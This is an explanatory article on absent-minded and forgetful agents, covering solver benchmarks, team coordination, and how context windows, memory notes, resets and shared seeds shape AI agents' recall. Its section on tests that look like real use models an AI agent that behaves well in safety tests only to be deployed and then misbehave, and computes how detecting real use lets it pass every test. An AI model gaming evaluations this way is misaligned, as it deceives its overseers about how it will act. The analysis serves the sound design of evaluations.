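Absent-minded agents need a different approach. The payoff of a lone agent without recall is a polynomial in its action probabilities, such as the driver's 4p − 3p², and maximising any polynomial over probabilities can be written as the decision problem of such an agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that even finding the best payoff to within a fixed margin is NP-complete. They therefore test methods that look for the causal thirder's equilibrium, a policy that no small change improves.

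Their benchmark, from February 2026, has 61 problems of three types. The *simulation problems* model an AI agent that may face safety tests before deployment and cannot tell a test from the real thing. In a small version, the agent faces one test with probability 4/5. Bad behaviour in the test ends the game with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, it expects

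(1/5 + 4/5 × g) × (10 − 9g)

The agent's expected payoff is largest at g ≈ 0.43, where it is about 3.33. The agent's absentmindedness is useful to the tester, because an agent with recall would behave well the first time and, if it had to choose again, would know that the test was over and behave badly. Its expected payoff would be 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 10 = 8.2, so the value of recall is about 2.5.

The second type resembles Battleship, except that the player remembers hits but forgets misses. It models a system that searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and has to delete what it learned about unsuitable ones. The third type consists of random trees.

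Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, with versions of gradient descent and *regret matching*. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. Most runs had a four-hour limit.

| Method | Problems where it matched the best payoff found | Problems where it converged |
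|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Regret matching plus, which resets negative totals to zero | 70.5% | 90.2% |

Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on problems of the other types with more than about 20,000. It took over four minutes on a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, while regret matching plus found the same payoff in one second.

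Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude in speed. The comparison with AMSGrad is closer. AMSGrad converged more often, and on a search problem with 2.2 million nodes it took 23 minutes, while regret matching plus took more than three hours. But AMSGrad stopped at a payoff of 15.87 on that problem, and regret matching plus reached 16.36. AMSGrad also benefited from tuning, since they report its best result from 27 settings, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

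None of the fast methods guarantees the best policy. On a random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a payoff of 0.69 before it ran out of time, while the best of the other methods in the published comparison reached 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem where all the gradient and regret-matching methods end up arbitrarily far below the optimum.

### Teams that agree on a plan beforehand

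Carminati and colleagues (May 2026) look for exact equilibria in mixed policies between two teams, or equivalently between two forgetful players. They assume that everyone always knows how many moves have passed, which rules out absentmindedness.

Their method replaces each team with a coordinator who forgets nothing. The coordinator sees only what the whole team will always know, and tells each member what to do in every situation that member might face. In their example, chance picks 0 or 1. A sender sees the number and publicly announces 0 or 1. The sender's partner and an opponent then each guess the number. The team gains 1 if the partner is right and the opponent wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

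The coordinator has four possible instructions for the sender: tell the truth, lie, always announce 0 or always announce 1. If the instruction was to tell the truth and the announcement is 0, the coordinator knows the number is 0 and tells the partner to guess 0. The coordinator tosses a coin to choose between truth and lie, so the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and the team averages 0. Without a shared coin, the team can guarantee no more than −1/2 on average.

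The coordinator has perfect recall, so the usual algorithms work on the new game, but that game can be very large. It has at most b^(2kd+d) nodes, where b is the largest number of actions at any point, d is the length of the game, and k measures how much the partners' information differs (k = 1 if they always know the same things). With b = 2, d = 10 and k = 3, the bound is 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹.

Carminati and colleagues shrink the representation by merging histories that leave the coordinator with the same belief. Its size is then at most proportional to N(b + 1)^(k+1), where N is the number of nodes in the original tree. In the example, N is at most 2,047, so the bound is 2,047 × 3⁴, or about 166,000.

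In the paper's experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low. For hold'em with two teams of two, k can reach 2,652, because each of the two partners may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

When both players can forget, computing the highest payoff that one of them can guarantee is Δ₂ᴾ-complete with mixed policies and Σ₂ᴾ-complete with behavioural policies. The problem is therefore no harder, and probably easier, for partners who can toss a shared coin beforehand than for partners who can't.

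## AI agents with limited context and memory resets

Tewolde and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that forgetting is easier to model in AI agents than in people. The software around an AI agent determines which text the agent receives at every step, whereas it is hard to establish exactly what a person remembers.

An agent built on a language model runs in a loop. The model receives text and produces a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The software adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Each output is a decision, and its parents are whatever the text contains. The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same between steps, so the agent can use an earlier event only if the text still contains information about it or the agent can look it up.

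### Within a session

The *context window* is all the text that a model can refer to while it generates a response. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the company's recent models and 200,000 in the others. Earlier messages and replies stay in the window in full, so no information edges are missing and the agent has perfect recall until the software removes something.

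Software can shorten the text in several ways, which delete different edges:

| What the software does | Edges into later decisions |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | All present |
| Removes the model's earlier reasoning | None from that reasoning |
| Clears old results from tools | None from those observations |
| Cuts off part of the old text | None from the part it cuts |
| Replaces old text with a summary | One from the summary, none from the text it replaces |
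| Starts a new session | None from the earlier session |

Removing an agent's earlier reasoning from its context makes it forget the actions it took there. Suppose a user asks the agent to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the agent picks one at random in its reasoning and replies that it is ready. Anthropic's older models do not receive their earlier reasoning when the user sends the next message, so the agent no longer has the number when the user guesses. Knowing its own policy doesn't help the agent recover the number, because the policy was to pick at random. Anthropic's newer models keep their reasoning by default.

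Clearing old tool results, which Anthropic offers for agents close to their token limit, makes the agent forget observations. An agent that looked up a price and placed an order may still see the order but not the price, like the shop manager who sees the window but has forgotten the weather.

Replacing old text with a summary is called *compaction*. OpenAI's version starts when the text passes a length the developer has set. It packs the key parts of the earlier conversation into an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, and drops the rest. In the graph, the summary is a node with edges from the old text and an edge to each later decision. If the model writes the summary, the node is one of the agent's own decisions, because a different way of summarising would be a different policy. If a program keeps a fixed share of the text, the node is a chance node whose probability table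 contains only zeros and ones. Developers who test agents can choose either kind, according to *Compaction*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Between sessions

Anthropic says its programming agent, Claude Code, carries knowledge between sessions through instruction files that users write and notes that the agent writes for itself. In an influence diagram, an instruction file is a decision by the user with edges to the agent's decisions in every session, while a note is a decision by the agent in one session with edges to its decisions in the next.

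The edge from the notes can carry little information at the start of a session, when the software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever is less. At four characters per token, 25 kilobytes is about 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window. The details are in other files, which the agent opens when it decides it needs them. Each of those files adds to the graph a decision about whether to open it and an observation that stays blank if the agent doesn't, as in the example of the firm that could ask for a letter of reference.

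An agent has no reason to save notes if it doesn't know it will forget. So when a developer gives Claude a tool for saving files, the system adds an instruction that includes the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment" (quoted in Anthropic's *Memory tool*). For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a list of features to build. Each later session reads these files before it starts work and updates the log before it ends.

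Anthropic's newer *dreaming* feature reviews past sessions and picks out memories that could help with later tasks (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026)). Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026) describes this as consolidating past transcripts in batches. In an influence diagram, dreaming adds a node with edges from several finished sessions, so a saved note can combine facts that no single session had together.

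Summaries and notes require someone to decide in advance what will matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these decisions are irreversible and can cause failures, because it is hard to know which parts of the text later steps will need. Anthropic's solution keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window and lets the agent request any part of it. The agent can then retrieve any old value, but it has to know where in the log to look.

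### A preference that has to survive a reset

In session one, a user tells the agent whether to use British or American spelling, with each equally likely. In session two, the agent writes a report and receives a payoff of 1 if it uses the right spelling and 0 otherwise. Let X be the user's preference, D₁ a one-bit note the agent writes in session one, D₂ the spelling it chooses in session two, and U the payoff. The edges X → D₁, X → U and D₂ → U are always present.

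If D₂ has no parents, the agent has one rule for both kinds of user. If it chooses British spelling with probability q, its expected payoff is 1/2 × q + 1/2 × (1 − q) = 1/2. With the edge D₁ → D₂, the agent can write a note, 1 for British and 0 for American, and follow it in session two. Its payoff is then 1, twice as high, so the value of recall is 2.

A note may be too short to record a preference fully. If there are N equally likely preferences and the note can take K ≤ N values, the agent can be right about at most one preference per value, so its best expected payoff is K/N. A one-bit note is enough to choose between two spellings, but with eight possible report formats, the best expected payoff is only 2/8 = 1/4.

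The relevance graph changes in a less obvious way:

| Edges into D₂ | Best payoff | Arrows between the two decision rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | None |
| From the note | 1 | Both |
| From the note and the preference | 1 | Π₂ → Π₁ |

Without the note, D₁ affects no payoff, so no rule is relevant to Π₁. D₁ is also an unobserved collider between Π₁ and X, so Π₁ is not relevant to Π₂. The agent has sufficient recall, although it can do no better than guess. With the note, the agent knows D₁ in session two, which opens the path Π₁ → D₁ ← X → U and makes Π₁ relevant to Π₂. Π₂ is also relevant to Π₁, because the agent does not know D₂ when it writes the note and the path Π₂ → D₂ → U is therefore open. This cycle means that an agent that relies on the note lacks sufficient recall. If the agent also observes the preference in session two, the path through X closes and only Π₂ remains relevant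 to Π₁.

The cycle arises because the two sessions need a shared code for the note. Writing 1 for American works just as well if both sessions use that code, but if they use opposite codes the payoff is 0. The agent can also get stuck at a payoff of 1/2. If session one writes the same note for every user, session two gains nothing by reading it, and if session two ignores the note, session one gains nothing by writing an accurate one, so each rule is a best response to the other. Notes in plain English mostly avoid this problem, because training has already given both sessions the same code.

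Notes can also go out of date. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides, warns that a note misdirects later work if it is kept after the reason for it has gone. Suppose half of all notes are old, and users with old notes have since picked a spelling afresh, so an old note is right half the time. New notes are always right. The agent can also ask the user, which guarantees the right spelling but lowers its payoff by 0.3. If the agent can't see a note's age, the note is right with probability 3/4, so following it gives an expected payoff of 0.75, compared with 0.7 for asking. If it can see the age, it follows new notes and asks about old ones, for an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.85. Claude Code records when the agent wrote a note, which supplies the information edge from the note's age to the agent's decision.

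### When a reset causes absentmindedness

All sessions of an agent normally use the same weights, which determine how the agent responds to any text. In the mechanised graph, one decision-rule node therefore has an edge to every decision in every session. As with the fishing crew, this constrains the agent only when the same decision context can occur twice. That can't happen within a session as long as the text keeps growing, but it can happen between sessions if the text doesn't show which session it is.

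Suppose an agent has to remind a customer about a bill exactly once. The software runs the agent in two sessions that begin with identical text, and the payoff is 1 for exactly one reminder and 0 otherwise. If the agent sends a reminder with probability p each time, it expects

2p(1 − p)

This is at most 1/2, which it reaches at p = 1/2. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text would send either two reminders or none, and get 0.

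If the text includes the session number, the agent can send the reminder in session one and stay silent in session two, for a payoff of 1. It still has no memory of session one, so it is forgetful but no longer absent-minded. Carminati and colleagues exclude absentmindedness in the same way. Without session numbers, the loss grows with the number of identical sessions. With ten of them, the agent does best to send the reminder with probability 1/10 each time, and exactly one reminder goes out with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

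Copies that run at the same time can be in this position too. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a system that recommends content on many people's phones. The copies cannot communicate during the day, and the developer wants to learn which content works. With a pure rule, every phone would show the same content and the developer would learn very little. If each of 1,000 phones tosses a coin to choose between two kinds of content, each kind will almost always appear on 450 to 550 phones. Independent randomisation barely reduces the payoff here, whereas it halves the payoff in the reminder example.

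### Independent sampling and shared seeds

A language model usually samples each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights and the text so far. Separate sessions sample independently, so the agent's policy is behavioural. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats behavioural strategies as the standard choice for players with imperfect recall, because mixed strategies implicitly assume memory.

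A developer can supply just that piece of memory. Before session one, the software draws a random number, the *seed*, and gives it to both sessions, but passes nothing else between them. If the seed determines everything the sessions do, the agent has a mixed policy, and the seed is the correlation node C. The table compares this with other ways of helping session two. The last row shows the most that forgetful Bob can guarantee in his game of matching pennies, with one move in each session.

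| Task | Independent sampling | Same seed | Session number | Note from session one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the right spelling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Send exactly one reminder | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies, payoff guaranteed | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

The seed helps Bob because he needs two matching moves that Alice can't predict. It cannot help with the spelling because the software draws the seed before the user states a preference. The seed does harm in the reminder task because two sessions with the same text and the same seed do the same thing.

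It was awkward to assume that a human Bob would pass along a random draw but not the move it led to. This is easy to arrange for an AI agent. But a second session with the same weights and seed could still work out the move by rerunning the first session, if it knew what text the first had received.

### Agents that should not remember

Some AI agents are designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, in which an AI driving assistant takes over whenever the driver makes a major error. The assistant then has to judge how good the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about them.

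An absent-minded driving assistant can't remember earlier takeovers, but it can still use information about how often drivers need them. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and need one takeover in the life of the car, while the other half are careless and need nine. Nine in ten takeovers then involve a careless driver. A designer who chooses one rule for all takeovers should therefore give careless drivers nine times the weight of careful ones, which is how thirders count in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

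In search problems, privacy can require absentmindedness and not just forgetting. For example, an agent in the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues looks for blood donors. If it kept a count of its turns, it could estimate how many unsuitable people it had seen and forgotten. It must therefore forget the count too, and it may consider the same person twice.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study agents that choose to forget in a way that others can verify. Their main example is a problem from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer will not pay for information without inspecting it, but has no reason to pay afterward. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 6. A buyer who has read it gets 10 by refusing to pay and 4 by paying. The seller foresees this and shows nothing, so both get 0.

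Now suppose the buyer sends an AI agent to read the information in an isolated session, which the software deletes if the agent declines to buy. Refusing is then worth 0 and buying is worth 4, so the agent buys and the seller gets 6. In the MAID, the buyer's later decision has an edge from a node that holds the information after a purchase and is blank after a refusal. As with Bobble, the gain depends on the other side knowing about the forgetting. If the buyer could secretly keep a copy, the outcome would be the same as without the deletion.

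Schlegel and Sun propose enforcing the deletion with *trusted execution environments*, hardware that isolates a program and lets outsiders check which code it is running. They cite work that found this slows AI chips by no more than 7%, but also attacks that extracted data from such hardware by, for example, observing how it accessed memory. The gains from trade come from their theoretical model and depend on the hardware being secure enough.

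Some products already omit information edges to protect confidentiality, but without guarantees of this kind. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Claude keeps a separate memory for each project to keep confidential discussions apart from other work. Anthropic says in its guidance on the memory tool that Claude usually refuses to save sensitive information, and advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to remove such information before their software writes it to a memory file.

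### Tests that look like real use

A company that tests an agent before release wants the results to predict what the agent will do afterwards. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. The cars in effect had an information edge from "test or road" to the decision about emissions. To remove that edge for an AI agent, the tester has to make the test look like real use and ensure that the agent doesn't remember being tested.

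To see what repeated testing does, take the payoffs from the earlier example (0 for failing a test, and after deployment 10 for bad behaviour or 1 for good), but suppose the tester always runs n tests and deploys the agent only if it passes them all. If the agent behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

gⁿ × (10 − 9g)

The best g is 10n ÷ (9n + 9), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

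| Tests | Agent behaves well each time | Agent is deployed | Agent is deployed and then behaves badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 55% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 58% | 10% |
| 5 | 93% | 68% | 5% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Tewolde and colleagues call this the *disciplining* effect of testing. With nine or more tests, the agent also behaves well in real use, where misbehaving would gain it 9, because it cannot rule out that it is still being tested. Testing also has a *screening* effect. An agent that behaves badly 10% of the time, whatever the payoffs, passes 20 tests in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while an agent that prefers to behave well always passes.

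Both effects weaken quickly if the agent can sometimes tell real use from a test. Suppose there is one test, and the agent recognises real use with probability t but never mistakes the test for real use. It behaves badly whenever it recognises real use and otherwise behaves well with probability g, so its expected payoff is g × (10 − 9(1 − t)g). Once t reaches 4/9, the agent's best choice is g = 1. It then passes the test every time and misbehaves in at least 44% of real cases, which is worse for the tester than the 25% in the first row.

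Tewolde and colleagues also let the tester use several kinds of test, such as city, highway and bad-weather tests for a self-driving car. An agent may then behave perfectly in one setting only so that it is deployed and can misbehave in another, so its behavior in the first setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in the second.

### Where the graph and the agent differ

An information edge is either present or absent, but language models often lose information gradually. Anthropic calls the decline in accuracy and recall as the text gets longer *context rot*, and elsewhere describes models as having a limited "attention budget". A model may fail to act on a preference the user stated half a million tokens ago, even though it is still in the context window.

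We can draw this by replacing the direct edge with a noisy observation, so that an agent whose copy of the preference is right 95% of the time gets 0.95. Or we can keep the edge and accept that the agent's rule uses it poorly. The right choice depends on whether a better rule is possible with the same context window. An engineering post by Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at retrieving information from long texts, which suggests that part of the loss came from the rule.

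Modellers can also leave out edges that exist. Suppose session one, besides hearing the user's preference, wrote a short document in British spelling and saved it in the project folder. If session two opens the folder, it can work out the preference without a note, and its payoff rises from 1/2 to 1. Claude Code depends on this kind of edge, since its agent doesn't write notes about anything it can learn from the code itself. A modeller therefore has to include the files, calendars and message histories that earlier sessions may have changed. In tests, too, an agent can learn from a file left over from an earlier run that its own run isn't the first.

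The theory also assumes that agents optimise. A lone agent that plays optimally cannot do worse with more information, but Anthropic found that one of its models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it thought it was near its context limit. Summaries didn't solve this, so the engineers had to reset the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work. The habit had largely gone in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". The best set of edges can therefore differ between models on the same task.

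An information edge makes information available to an agent, but the agent may not use it well. Anthropic says that Claude treats instruction files as context and may not follow them strictly, and that it follows files of more than 200 lines less closely. If session two follows its one-bit note only 90% of the time, the agent averages 0.9, although the graph allows 1.

Training sets the weights before any session starts, much as the driver plans in the bar. Unlike exact optimisation, however, a training method that makes small improvements can stop at a causal thirder's equilibrium instead of the best plan. How closely the training of a large language model resembles such a method is an open question.

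### What has been measured

Measurements so far mostly concern whole systems. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start *subagents*, which work on part of a task in fresh context windows, improved its results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In MAID terms, a subagent's decisions have edges from its instructions but not from the main agent's earlier work. The gain may come from deleting those edges, but subagents also add computation and can work in parallel, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. The account of Sonnet 4.5 stopping early is based on engineers' observations and includes no numbers.

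The results on testing and privacy come from mathematical models, and Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 benchmark involves no trained language models. The payoffs of 10 and 1 are assumed, and nobody has shown that a real language model weighs the chance of being in a test the way the calculation requires.

Decision rules are easier to measure in AI agents than in people. An experimenter can give a model the same text many times and count how often it takes each action, without the model remembering earlier trials. If it sends the reminder in 30 of 100 runs, the estimate of p is 0.3, and two identical sessions should produce exactly one reminder about 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Running pairs of sessions would test this prediction. A rate well away from 42% would mean the sessions differ in some way the graph leaves out, such as a date in the text or a file that the first session changed.
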